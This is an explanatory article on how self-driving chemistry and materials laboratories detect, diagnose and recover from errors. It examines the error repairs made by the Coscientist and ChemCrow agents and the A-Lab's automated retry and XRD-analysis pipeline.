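# Error handling and recovery in self-driving chemistry and materials laboratories

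## What a self-driving laboratory does and how its runs fail

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose what to try next. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to look for better reaction conditions, catalysts, battery electrolytes and solid compounds, usually because there are too many combinations to try by hand. Some workflows run without anyone, while others include steps that need a person (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*). The idea is decades old, but it has drawn wider attention since 2023 through systems such as the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders, and Coscientist and ChemCrow, in which a language model plans the work and calls the tools.

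Runs in these laboratories go wrong in ordinary ways, such as when a gripper drops a vial, a sensor drifts, or a program specifies the wrong volume. Knowing how such faults were detected, and who or what corrected them, helps readers judge whether to trust the discoveries these laboratories publish and how much laboratory work an AI system could do without skilled people.

### One turn of the loop

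*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) dates the first published self-driving laboratory for optimizing a chemical reaction to 1988. It reacted phosphotungstic acid with various drug molecules. A robotic arm moved the materials, and a spectrophotometer tracked the reaction by measuring how much light the solution absorbed. The system could raise the yield by changing the amount of acid or the reaction time.

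One turn of such a loop begins with a plan. The software picks an amount of acid and a time, say 20 minutes, and translates them into commands to fetch a vial, add a volume and wait. The arm and the dispensers execute the commands, and the spectrophotometer then measures the solution's absorbance. The software interprets this reading by using a calibration curve from solutions of known strength to convert absorbance into concentration, and then converts concentration into yield. It compares that yield with the earlier ones and chooses the next amount and time. The loop is closed when each measured result feeds into the choice of the next experiment. A series of experiments towards one goal is called a campaign.

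A closed loop can still require a good deal of human work. RoboChem, a platform that optimizes light-driven reactions, connects its pumps and reactor to an inline analyser and chooses the conditions for its next experiment. But researchers still define the range of conditions, prepare the stock solutions and isolate the products, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*.

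Many current laboratories choose the next experiment by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results. For any untried condition *x*, the model predicts an outcome μ(*x*) with an uncertainty σ(*x*), and a scoring rule called the acquisition function combines the two. A common rule is μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where κ sets the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 70%, give or take 2, at one reaction time and 62%, give or take 10, at another. With κ = 2 the scores are 74 and 82, so the laboratory tries the less certain option. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, call Bayesian optimization a natural starting point where each experiment is costly and trials are few.

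The method depends heavily on the quality of its data. In a simulated search, Volk and Abolhasani (2024, *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*) found that the algorithm performed worse as they added more random noise to the results. Random noise tends to average out, but a fault that consistently lowers the yield in one region of the search would lead the model to avoid conditions that may be good.

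### Five causes of one low number

If the 1988 apparatus reported a yield of 5% when the model had predicted 60%, most people would call that a failed run, a term that covers at least five different events.

The plan or the program may have been wrong. For example, the software may have specified two minutes instead of twenty. Crude mistakes produce a signal because the code crashes or a check rejects the command before anything moves. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks value ranges, device capabilities and the order of steps before a run starts, but a wrong value inside the permitted range passes these checks. Xu and colleagues observe that an instruction such as "add the reagent and heat gently" leaves the quantity, units and temperature unspecified. A language model can fill these gaps with a valid command for the wrong experiment.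 The right response is to rewrite the plan, because running it again repeats the mistake.

An equipment exception, a fault that the system registers, is easier to see. Yang and colleagues cite a liquid handler that reports "no liquid detected" and an instrument that stops responding. The condition of the sample is often still unclear. After a communication timeout, for example, the controlling script may be unable to tell whether the command ran fully, partly or not at all. A person or an automated check has to determine which happened before the laboratory repeats the step, discards the sample or calls for help.

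Equipment can also fail without raising an exception. Xu and colleagues report that common air-displacement pipettes lose accuracy with liquids above 100 centipoise, about a hundred times the viscosity of water. The pipette completes its motion and the software logs a completed transfer, but the wrong volume goes into the vial. This is a silent failure, in which a bad result is recorded as a good one. Weighing each transfer on a balance can expose the error. One system that did this and adjusted the pipetting speeds reduced the error to 5% for liquids as thick as 1,275 centipoise.

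A measurement can fail even when the reaction went well, for example because a bubble sits in the light path or the lamp is wearing out. A blank or off-scale reading reveals the fault, but slow drift shows no such sign. Yang and colleagues give the example of an incubator whose sensor has drifted but which still displays the temperature the user set. The laboratory should measure a reference sample, recalibrate if necessary, and then remeasure the original sample, provided that measuring doesn't damage it. This avoids the waste of making a new sample. The laboratory should also keep the bad reading out of the model.

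The fourth possibility is that nothing went wrong. The reaction ran as planned, the instrument measured it properly, and these conditions give a 5% yield. This low yield is a valid negative result, and the right response is to keep it and use it to choose the next experiment. A laboratory that treats negative results as faults will waste material on retries, and if it deletes them, it loses the information that would have kept it from returning to the same conditions.

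The last cause is misinterpreting a correct measurement. For example, a spectrophotometer may record the absorbance correctly, but the software attributes another substance's absorbance to the product or subtracts a background that wasn't there. The system detects no fault because no component malfunctioned. The error can also make a result look better than it is, which is worse in practice because few people check good results for errors. The remedy is to analyze the raw data a second time or to use a second technique that depends on a different property of the sample.

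Xu and colleagues point out that execution faults, true negatives and ambiguous measurements can all show up as the same low or missing response. They hold that only an independent physical reference, such as a balance reading or a pressure trace, can tell them apart.

### Reading a powder pattern

In laboratories that make solids, a wrong reading is usually a misidentified sample, and the instrument is usually a powder X-ray diffractometer. In powder X-ray diffraction (XRD), layers of atoms a distance *d* apart in a crystal reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ that satisfy *n*λ = 2*d* sin θ, where *n* is a whole number. Each crystalline substance, or phase, therefore produces its own set of peaks, which software can compare with the patterns of known structures. A sample with several phases gives the sum of their patterns, often with overlapping peaks. Small amounts of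 a phase can disappear into the background, and glassy material gives no sharp peaks. Closely related structures can give almost the same pattern. For instance, an ordered arrangement of two metals in a compound may add only a few weak peaks, which vanish when the metals share the same positions at random, an arrangement crystallographers call cation disorder.

Rietveld refinement goes further than matching peaks. The software calculates a complete pattern from a model of the crystal structures that might be present, then adjusts the model (the dimensions of the repeating unit, the atomic positions, the amount of each phase, the shapes of the peaks) to minimize Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ,measured − *y*ᵢ,calculated)², the weighted sum of squared differences in intensity over all the angles. The fitted model provides estimates of how much of each phase the sample contains. However, the fit can only divide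 the intensity among the structures it was given, and a wrong structure with a similar pattern may fit fairly well. A careful crystallographer examines the remaining mismatch and checks whether the fitted values make physical sense. Researchers later disagreed over whether automated refinement could replace that judgement in the A-Lab.

### Detection, diagnosis, correction and the check afterwards

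Handling an error takes four steps. The first three are detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing the problem, and correcting the plan, the equipment or the sample. The last is checking whether the laboratory has recovered, meaning that it has returned to valid operation with samples and later measurements still usable.

A system can be good at one of detection, diagnosis and recovery but poor at another, because they draw on different resources. A camera can detect a dropped vial and the diagnosis is obvious, but picking the vial up is hard. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had people deal with staged faults by steering a robot arm remotely. Finishing an interrupted vial transfer took movement in only two directions, while retrieving a fallen vial took all six of the arm's independent motions.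 With sensor drift, by contrast, recalibration is routine, but someone first has to notice that it is needed.

Tests of fault handling have begun to reflect this. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated laboratory robots, scores how well a system detects a failure separately from how well it identifies the failure's location, type and severity and plans a correction. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether a system could tell that a failure had occurred or assign it to a coarse category.

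Diagnosis matters mainly because it determines the correction. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory platform that handles familiar device errors by itself and sorts the rest by recorded cause. If a device dropped its connection or a sensor timed out, the software rebuilds the platform and restarts the campaign. It does not restart after a configuration error, an impossible recipe or a programming fault, because the same failure would recur. Limits on automatic restarts remain in force after a server reboot, so rebooting can't erase a run of failures and let the robot carry on. Choosing the response by recorded cause is sensible, but it doesn't work for silent failures, which leave no record of a cause.

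Good records make failures easier to diagnose. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a log that stores the model's proposal, the safety decision, the command and the device's reply as separate, linked events. A reader could use it to distinguish between a bad proposal, an action that the safety check blocked and a device failure. They have not yet systematically validated the log on hardware.

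Laboratories differ most from ordinary software in how they correct errors. A program can usually repeat a failed web request safely, but dispensing a second time changes the amount, concentration and possibly purity of the vial's contents. Xu and colleagues propose labeling every operation as safe to repeat (such as taking another photograph), possible to undo or to discard and remake, or certain to consume the sample. A remade sample needs a new identifier because it has its own history.

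The final check is easy to skip because the alarm has stopped and the machine is moving again. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, ask for evidence of recovery beyond cleared alarms, and note that a pump may execute its command while the delivered volume remains unknown. The 1988 reaction would have the same problem with time. If the arm jammed for ten minutes and then freed itself, the reaction would continue during the jam, and the software would record a 30-minute result as a 20-minute one.

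### Levels of autonomy

Reviews often sum up how much a laboratory does for itself on a five-level scale, which borrows from the levels that the automotive engineering body SAE International uses for self-driving cars. A 2020 proposal, *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, spelled out the analogy, with the investigator as the driver and the equipment as the vehicle. Tobias and Wahab give this version:

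| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted operation | Helps with defined tasks, such as dispensing liquids |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Takes over at least one intellectual task, such as writing a protocol |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Runs whole cycles and learns from the results; people step in only for anomalies |
| 4 | High autonomy | Also revises the hypotheses that people gave it |
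| 5 | Full autonomy | Works from broad research goals alone; not yet achieved |

Published levels are usually assigned by a platform's builders or the writers of a review, and their judgements differ. Tobias and Wahab put the University of Liverpool's mobile robot chemist, which ran 688 experiments in eight days, at level 3. The review *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it at level 4. They disagree partly because the second review defines level 4 as adapting to unusual conditions, while Tobias and Wahab define it as revising hypotheses. A system could revise hypotheses very well and still be unable to deal with a jammed gripper. Tobias and Wahab place the A-Lab at level 4, as do Wu and colleagues, but that rating alone is weak evidence of how it copes with faults.

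Tobias and Wahab also describe an alternative that grades hardware and software separately. It removes some of the confusion, but even its top hardware grade leaves restocking, resetting and maintenance to people.

Volk and Abolhasani suggest reporting how long a platform has run without human help and how long with it. Their microdroplet reactor could run for a month without stopping or needing to be cleaned, but one ingredient degraded within two days and someone had to prepare a fresh batch each time. They therefore give the reactor's demonstrated unassisted lifetime as two days.

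## Errors that Coscientist and ChemCrow corrected in their demonstrations

Much of the early evidence that an AI system can correct its own mistakes in a laboratory comes from Coscientist and ChemCrow, two agents, or language models that use tools. Gabe Gomes's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist, and a team from the Swiss university EPFL, the University of Rochester and IBM Research built ChemCrow. Both teams used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Each team published a preprint in 2023 and then a journal paper, in December 2023 for Coscientist and May 2024 for ChemCrow.

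The Coscientist and ChemCrow examples are single demonstrations with a model that is now several generations old. The developers set the tasks, ran them and chose which episodes to describe. Their papers can't be used to judge how reliable today's agents are, but they describe what went wrong and what prompted the correction, often in more detail than later accounts.

### How an error reaches Coscientist's planner

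*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes Coscientist, whose core is a GPT-4 chat session called the Planner. A user types a request such as "Perform multiple Suzuki reactions", and the Planner responds with one of four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to a second language model, which searches the web and writes an answer. PYTHON runs a calculation. DOCUMENTATION looks up information in an equipment manual. EXPERIMENT sends finished code to a machine or gives a person a procedure to carry out by hand. The output of each command goes back into the chat as a new message, and the Planner picks its next command.

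This design needs no extra component for error correction. If a script crashes, the Planner receives the error message as it would a result, and can write another script. But the design has no separate check for a script that runs without crashing and gives a wrong answer.

Two calculations in the preprint's appendix show the difference. In the first, the agent had to calculate how much of two reactants it needed to make about 100 mg of biphenyl by a simple Suzuki reaction. Its first script imported SymPy, an algebra package that was not installed, and Python returned an error naming the missing package. The agent rewrote the script in basic Python but did not include a command to print the answer. It then received a message saying that Python had returned nothing and that it should use the print function. The third script worked, giving 0.102 g of bromobenzene and 0.079 g of phenylboronic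 acid.

Boiko and colleagues call this ability to correct code the agent's most remarkable reasoning capability. The errors in this episode were easy to fix, though. The first script never used the SymPy functions it imported, so removing them did no harm, and the second message contained the solution.

In the other calculation, the agent planned a synthesis of the sweetener aspartame. It correctly found through a web search that aspartame is a methyl ester of two linked amino acids. It then calculated the masses of the two amino acids but left out the methyl group. The script ran without an error message and printed 45.2 mg and 56.1 mg, and the agent moved on to searching for a laboratory procedure. The developers noticed the omission themselves. They suggest that the agent could correct it if given a suitable example synthesis, but the recorded session ends before any correction.

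### The heater-shaker repair

Coscientist made its best-known repair in its most ambitious demonstration, when the group asked it to carry out a Suzuki and a Sonogashira coupling. Both reactions use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-containing molecules. Coscientist had an Opentrons OT-2, a liquid-handling robot that runs Python protocols. One plate held stock solutions of the possible ingredients, including several halogen-containing reactants, two catalysts and two bases. A second plate, for the reactions, sat on a module that heats and shakes it.

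The group chose this heater-shaker because GPT-4 could not have learned its commands in training. Opentrons released the device after September 2021, when the model's training data ended.

The agent first searched the web for the proportions and conditions of the two reactions. It then chose ingredients from the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote a protocol. The protocol used the wrong name for a heater-shaker method (a command in a software library). Python requires the exact name, so even a plausible guess fails.

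The agent then used its DOCUMENTATION command. The group had converted each of the manual's 14 sections into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. The software also converts the agent's question into an embedding, finds the sections with the closest embeddings and returns as many as fit within a set length. Once the relevant text was in the chat, the agent replaced the wrong name, and the robot ran the new version. The group describes this retrieval step as critical, because the model had no other source for the heater-shaker's commands.

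Neither the preprint nor the journal version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, explains how the agent found out that the name was wrong. The preprint mentions only the model's "noticing the mistake," and neither version prints an error message. Since the system returns software errors to the Planner, a Python error was probably the trigger. If so, the software detected the fault, and the model diagnosed and corrected it.

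The failed attempt also probably wasted no reagents. If the robot's software rejected the protocol before the run began, no liquid had moved. The demonstration doesn't test recovery when a robot stops halfway through dispensing, which is harder.

### What the chromatograms establish

After the robot ran the protocol, the group analyzed the mixtures by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. Gas chromatography separates a mixture by how long each component takes to pass through a heated column. Mass spectrometry then breaks each component into charged fragments and measures their masses, which gives a pattern that chemists can compare with that of a pure sample.

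The Suzuki mixture gave a signal at 9.53 minutes whose mass spectrum matched that of biphenyl, the expected product. The Sonogashira mixture gave a signal at 12.92 minutes with the right mass for tolane and fragments that closely resembled those of the reference compound. This is good evidence that both products were in the wells, and it is better evidence than many software demonstrations offer because the agent's plan was tested with real chemicals.

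The chromatographic signal doesn't establish how well the reactions worked. The preprint's appendix shows only the two chromatograms, and neither the preprint nor the main text of the Nature paper gives a yield or describes a repeat of the physical couplings. A signal like this could come from a reaction that converted 5% of the starting material or from one that converted 90%. To tell these apart, the group would have had to calibrate the signal against known amounts.

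Finding biphenyl also doesn't prove that the Suzuki reaction worked, because palladium can make biphenyl by joining two molecules of phenylboronic acid to each other. This side reaction is usually minor, but using a partner with an extra chemical group would have given a product that the side reaction can't make.

Gomes's group repeated the planning stage, and the agent's choices varied. For example, it picked bromobenzene more often for Suzuki reactions than for Sonogashira reactions, and its preferred base changed with the catalyst. It never chose phenylboronic acid, a Suzuki ingredient, for the Sonogashira reaction. The aspartame plan from the same project contained a plain chemistry mistake, although the group writes that the system "does not make chemistry mistakes." That claim may be fair for choosing among a handful of labeled solutions.

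### Hands, hints and a bubble

During the Coscientist work, someone moved the plates by hand because the setup wasn't fully automated. The group reports that humans made no decisions in the coupling experiments. It also writes in the list of author contributions that Boiko "assisted and oversaw" the chemistry experiments, but doesn't describe the assistance.

The agent needed a hint to work out which of three wells held red, yellow and blue dye. It wrote a protocol to dilute a little of each and asked for absorbance measurements from a plate reader. The message announcing the data included the hint, an instruction to think first about how different colors absorb light. The agent then found the wavelength each sample absorbed most strongly (530, 430 and 630 nanometers) and correctly identified the dyes as red, yellow and blue.

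This hint supplied the key idea, since a dye's color comes from the light it doesn't absorb. An agent that matched each absorption peak to the color of light at that wavelength would have identified the red dye as green. The preprint includes the hint only in its appendix, and its main text reports that the agent solved the problem. The main text of the Nature version states that the agent required a guiding prompt.

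Coscientist wrote code to analyze a caffeine sample at Emerald Cloud Lab, a company whose instruments customers control remotely. GPT-4 hadn't learned the lab's programming language in training, but Coscientist wrote valid code when given the documentation. The analysis used high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column and records what comes out. Emerald's software chose the column, solvents and other settings. The code ran successfully, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample.

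Nothing in the published account suggests that the software raised an alarm or that the agent noticed the bubble. The group saw it in the results and concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality control. The method that fixed the heater-shaker protocol would not have helped with this silent failure, because the code contained no error to look up.

Emerald staff and university collaborators later worked on this problem in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory* (2025). They describe bubbles as common and note that finding and resolving them typically takes an expert analytical chemist. They trained a detector on examples that people had helped to label. This is more promising than asking the agent to reread its code, because the evidence of a bubble is in the instrument's trace.

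### "(Semi-)autonomously"

The group's description of Coscientist became somewhat more cautious between the preprint and the Nature paper. The preprint concludes that the system is capable of "autonomously designing, planning, and executing complex scientific experiments." The Nature paper's corresponding passage calls it a proof of concept and uses "(semi-)autonomously," which leaves the degree of autonomy open, although the introduction still describes the system as performing experiments autonomously. For the couplings, the software chose the ingredients and wrote the protocol, while people set up the equipment and carried the plates.

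The simpler story told in publicity could easily lead a reader to think that the whole process, from the request to the chromatogram, ran without anyone in the room. In Chemistry World, Gomes says that the system plans, designs and runs reactions "from a single English prompt." An account hosted by Carnegie Mellon University does mention the hint in the color task, but calls it "a little nudge in the right direction" and adds, "The AI did the rest." It presents the couplings as a final exam.

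Some reviews have claimed more than the original work did. *AI in drug design*, a 2025 review, credits Coscientist with orchestrating iterative experiments to optimize reaction conditions. In that part of the study, the agent proposed conditions and received yields from existing datasets. This tested whether GPT-4 could use earlier results to choose better conditions, but no robot ran the reactions, so there were no dropped plates, bubbles or bad measurements to recover from.

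### ChemCrow's loop with RoboRXN

ChemCrow gives GPT-4 a set of 18 tools, many of them specialized chemistry programs. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model writes a thought, names a tool and supplies its input. The model then stops while the program runs the tool, and continues after reading the result. One tool connects the model to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic synthesis platform, which users operate over the internet.

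For a request such as "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent," the agent finds a suitable molecule and queries IBM's planning software, which predicts a synthesis route and turns it into a list of machine actions, with solvents and conditions. The list often won't run as written. Typical errors from the platform are "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action," and a person usually has to fix them.

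ChemCrow automates this repair. It retrieves the platform's errors and warnings, has the language model edit the action list (by adding solvent, for instance), and resubmits it, repeating these steps until the platform accepts the whole procedure. This closely resembles the heater-shaker repair. In both cases, outside software rejects an instruction and returns a reason, and the model revises the text until the software stops rejecting it.

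The validator checks the written procedure before any chemistry happens. Acceptance means that the procedure is executable by the validator's criteria, not that the ingredients will react or that the product will survive purification. An edit that gets a procedure accepted may even make the reaction worse. For example, if two dissolved molecules have to meet to react, doubling the volume of solvent halves both concentrations, so the mixture needs about twice as long to reach the same conversion. A check on the amount of solvent wouldn't reveal this slowdown.

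Once the procedure is valid, the tool asks the user for permission to start. It returns a success message when the robot launches the procedure, so "success" in the agent's record means only that the run began. The message would remain even if a valve stuck ten minutes later. Someone has to read the later analysis to find out whether the platform made anything.

### Four known compounds and one missed wavelength

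The platform made the four products ChemCrow requested: the insect repellent DEET and three catalysts named after the chemists Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. All four were known compounds. The appendix to the preprint *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the procedures, each of which is a one-step reaction. DEET took an hour at 25 °C, Schreiner's catalyst took an hour at 60 °C, and the other two each took 24 hours at room temperature.

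The evidence for each product is its mass, which the team measured after separating a small sample by liquid chromatography and then compared with the calculated mass. The values were 192.14 and 192 for DEET, and 413.14 and 413 for Takemoto's catalyst. A match like this is fairly convincing for familiar reactions with known ingredients, but it can't distinguish molecules that have the same atoms in different arrangements. Two of the catalysts are chiral, so each has a mirror-image form with the same mass.

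The appendix gives no yields for these four syntheses, and some of its quantities are inconsistent. For Schreiner's catalyst, it lists 0.4 ml of a one-molar solution as 4 millimoles, ten times what that volume contains. This may only be an error in the write-up, but it would make it harder to reproduce the reaction or estimate its efficiency.

In the journal version, but not the preprint, Bran and colleagues say that someone with access to the tools could use them individually, "with likely the same result." IBM's software planned the routes and IBM's robot carried them out. ChemCrow connected the two and fixed the procedures, which saves a chemist time and may allow a less experienced person to use the platform. The successful syntheses are therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's own knowledge of chemistry.

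The team also used ChemCrow to look for a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths. The agent cleaned a dataset, trained a statistical model on it and proposed a molecule to match a target absorption peak of 369 nanometers. The measured peak was 336 nanometers. Bran and colleagues say the molecule had approximately the desired property, and count it as a discovery because it was new.

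Whether a miss of 33 nanometers matters depends on the use, and the paper doesn't set a tolerance in advance. A closed loop would feed the measured 336 nanometers back into the model and try another molecule. The paper describes no such step, so the exercise provides no evidence that ChemCrow can learn from a disappointing result. *AI in drug design* repeats 369 nanometers as the predicted value, in a passage that leaves out the measured one.

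The robot didn't make the chromophore either. The procedure is ordinary bench work in two steps, with round-bottom flasks and a purification column after each step. The team confirmed the product by mass and by nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives information about how the atoms are connected. The chromophore was therefore identified more thoroughly than the compounds the robot made.

### Four chemists and a GPT-4 grader

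ChemCrow's developers also compared its answers with those of GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks, such as planning a synthesis, designing a molecule or explaining a reaction. Four expert chemists judged the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion. To disguise which system had written each answer, the team shuffled the order and rewrote ChemCrow's output in a more ordinary style. A separate GPT-4 session, called EvaluatorGPT, graded the same answers.

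The chemists preferred ChemCrow overall, particularly on the harder tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for plain GPT-4. Plain GPT-4 did better on a few easy tasks, such as making DEET or paracetamol, where it could rely on memorized procedures. However, EvaluatorGPT rated plain GPT-4 higher overall.

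The grader, EvaluatorGPT, made a serious error on Takemoto's catalyst. GPT-4 proposed a six-step route that used unnecessary protecting groups and didn't lead to the catalyst. ChemCrow proposed joining two ingredients in one step, essentially the reaction that RoboRXN carried out. EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 the higher grade and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis," although a chemist could reject GPT-4's confident, well-organized answer by following the steps.

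The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the team told EvaluatorGPT to grade whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, while the chemists scored the chemistry separately. EvaluatorGPT also had no tools for looking things up. A newer model, or the same model with a reaction database, might do much better. Still, Bran and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer.

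If a laboratory has an agent review its own work, a second session with the same model may catch an arithmetic slip or a skipped step, but it will tend to repeat the first session's mistakes about chemistry. RoboRXN's validator contains far less knowledge than GPT-4 in most respects, but it was better at its narrow job because it judged procedures by the platform's requirements, not by how well they were written.

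A small repeatability test supports the same conclusion. The developers ran ChemCrow five times on one question about how two catalysts change a reaction. The prediction tool returned the right products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misread the text code for one product. It mistook an alkane for an alkene (a molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond) and based a false explanation on that error. No tool flagged the error, and it went into the final answer.

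### Repairs that start with a message

The successful repairs by Coscientist and ChemCrow all began, or very probably began, with a specific error message. These messages reported a missing Python package, a method name that didn't exist, or too little solvent for a platform to run. GPT-4 was good at writing new text in response to such messages, and in 2023 it wasn't obvious that a language model could do this with unfamiliar laboratory equipment. No error message reported the missing methyl group, the air bubble or the misread product code, and in the published accounts people found all three.

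An explicit error message helps only if the model can act on it, and it takes repeated trials to show how far that ability extends. In Coscientist's optimization exercise, each proposal had to follow a strict data format, and the software returned an error message whenever it couldn't read one. GPT-4 could do the exercise, but the older GPT-3.5 broke the format so often that it produced very few usable results.

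The papers don't report those trials for the repairs they feature. If an agent could fix a wrong method name only one time in three, a team that tried it three times would still have about a 70% chance of getting at least one success to write about. Nothing suggests that either group hid failures, but neither paper reports how many protocols contained errors, how many the agent repaired, or how many attempts it needed, so a repair rate can't be calculated.

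Outsiders could not easily fill this gap for Coscientist. The group held back the full data, code and prompts until the United States had regulations on AI in science, citing safety concerns. It released a simpler implementation and warned that this might not give the same results. The journal's reviewers could use the working system through a web application, which is some reassurance that the described behavior was real.

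Later systems have made error repair a more deliberate part of their design. *AutoLabs* (2026) describes a group of agents built around self-correction, and other systems have run experiments for days at a time. R&D World reports that in a 2026 chemistry project with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, people still approved the experiments, made minor corrections to the procedures and ran the final validation by hand. Researchers have also begun to plant faults and count how many an agent fixes, so they can calculate a repair rate, which wasn't possible with the 2023 demonstrations.

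## How the A-Lab retried failed syntheses over 17 days

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes compounds by heating mixtures of powders. The furnace gives no error message when a mixture turns into the wrong compound, so the lab measures the powder afterwards, and its software chooses another recipe if the synthesis failed. Coscientist and ChemCrow, by contrast, corrected written instructions after other software had rejected them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports on 17 days in which the A-Lab tried 353 recipes for 57 target compounds.

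The retries were meant to respond to negative results, in which a properly made sample contained too little of the target. People dealt with broken crucibles and other equipment problems separately, so the campaign provides little evidence about recovery from equipment faults. It does show how software can look for the chemical reason behind a bad result and act on it.

### From powder to diffraction pattern

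The A-Lab uses solid-state synthesis, mixing solid starting materials and heating them until they react. The team picked targets that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, and that should survive in open air.

One robot arm serves a station that weighs out the powders, mixes them with ethanol and ceramic balls for nine minutes, and pipettes the slurry into a crucible to dry. A second arm loads the crucibles, up to eight at a time, into one of four furnaces. The furnace holds them at the chosen temperature for four hours and then lets them cool. At the last station, a shaker grinds each sample to a powder, and a third arm spreads the powder on a holder and puts the holder in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan.

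A model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed the first recipes for each target, up to five in all. In their supplementary notes, Szymanski and colleagues describe this process for MgNi(PO3)4. The model first proposed the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. It then adapted the ingredients for BaMg2(PO4)2, a known compound it rated as similar, by replacing barium carbonate with nickel oxide.

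A second model predicted a heating temperature for each mixture. The laboratory averaged the predictions for each target so that all the first mixtures for that target could share a furnace. This saved time, but the retries could not use a temperature above that average.

### The measurement that triggers a retry

The A-Lab retries a target if none of the first recipes gives an estimated yield above 50%. "Yield" here means the target's share, by weight, of the crystalline phases the software finds in the sample. The laboratory has no other automatic test of whether a synthesis worked, so the decisions to retry and to stop both depend on the software's analysis of the diffraction pattern.

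The software first uses a neural network to identify phases from the measured pattern. The team trained a separate network for each target on simulated patterns of the known compounds that contain the same elements. They simulated 200 patterns per compound, with variations such as strained crystals and stray impurity peaks. The software runs the network 100 times on each measured pattern, randomly switching off half of a subset of its connections each time. It takes the most frequent answer as the identified phase and the share of runs that agree as the confidence.

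To analyze a mixture, the software identifies one phase, subtracts its peaks and analyzes what is left, repeating until no remaining peak exceeds 5% of the original maximum (Szymanski, Bartel and colleagues, 2021, *A probabilistic deep learning approach*). Misidentifying the first phase would cause errors in every later subtraction, so the software follows several candidates and keeps the combination with the highest average confidence.

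The network is trained on a pattern simulated from a calculated crystal structure because it has no measured pattern of the target. Such calculations tend to overestimate the volume of the unit cell. In a test set, the error in volume averaged 4.0%, which a correction model reduced to 1.8%. For a peak at 30°, this reduces the error in the expected position from about 0.4° to 0.2°. The remaining error may still be large enough to confuse the target with a compound of similar structure.

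On simulated two-phase mixtures, the 2021 version of the software correctly identified 92% of majority phases and 64% of minority phases, which made up 10–30% of the sample. The 50% rule depends mainly on the majority phase, so the software is fairly well suited to deciding whether to retry. It is much weaker at identifying minor by-products, which is often necessary for working out why a synthesis failed.

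A second program then performs the Rietveld refinement, choosing at each step which parameters to adjust. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for improving the fit, on eight diffraction patterns of a single compound, Li2MnO3. They tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, and it got the proportions about right. The program had to handle targets containing 33 different elements, so this training and testing was narrow.

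The refinement starts from the phases that the network identified, so a wrong structure with similar peaks could pass both steps. People took over when the automated fit was poor, but a good fit to the wrong structure wouldn't have alerted them. Underestimating the yield wastes some runs on retries, but reporting a target that isn't there ends the search and records the failure as a success. The main dispute about the campaign came to be whether the A-Lab's identifications were right.

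*Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, describes a newer analysis tool, now used in the A-Lab, that lists every combination of phases that fits a pattern well. For one sample, it found four combinations that fit almost equally well. They shared two main phases and differed in the third, minor one. A retry algorithm given only one of these combinations might record a reaction that never happened. Fei and colleagues suggest that decision-making algorithms may handle such misreadings less well than human experts do.

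### How ARROWS3 chooses the next recipe

Many optimization methods compare yields and move towards the better ones. This is difficult with new inorganic compounds because most attempts produce none of the target, as *Toward autonomous design and synthesis of novel inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) points out. If five recipes all yield zero, comparing their yields gives no hint about which to change.

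The A-Lab's retry algorithm, ARROWS3 (Autonomous Reaction Route Optimization with Solid-State Synthesis), uses information from the by-products of failed syntheses. It relies on two ideas from solid-state chemistry. The first is that solids tend to react two at a time, because atoms move slowly in them and reactions start where two grains touch. The second is that if the early reactions release most of the available energy, little is left to drive the last step, so the reaction stalls.

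The algorithm first retries a failed mixture with a fresh sample at a temperature 300 °C lower, so a mixture that failed at 1,000 °C gets a second attempt at 700 °C. The lower temperature is meant to reveal intermediate compounds, which the diffractometer can detect if the reactions stop partway. If the products look new, the laboratory raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C until the yield exceeds 50% or the mixture reaches its original temperature.

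ARROWS3 then identifies which reactions took place. When a new phase appears, it searches the substances present at the start or at the next lower temperature for pairs that could combine to form that phase. If only one pair has the right elements in workable proportions, it records that pair, the product and the temperature range. For example, mixtures of barium carbonate, chromium oxide and other oxides contained barium chromate after heating to 700 °C, so the algorithm recorded that barium carbonate and chromium oxide react at or below 700 °C.

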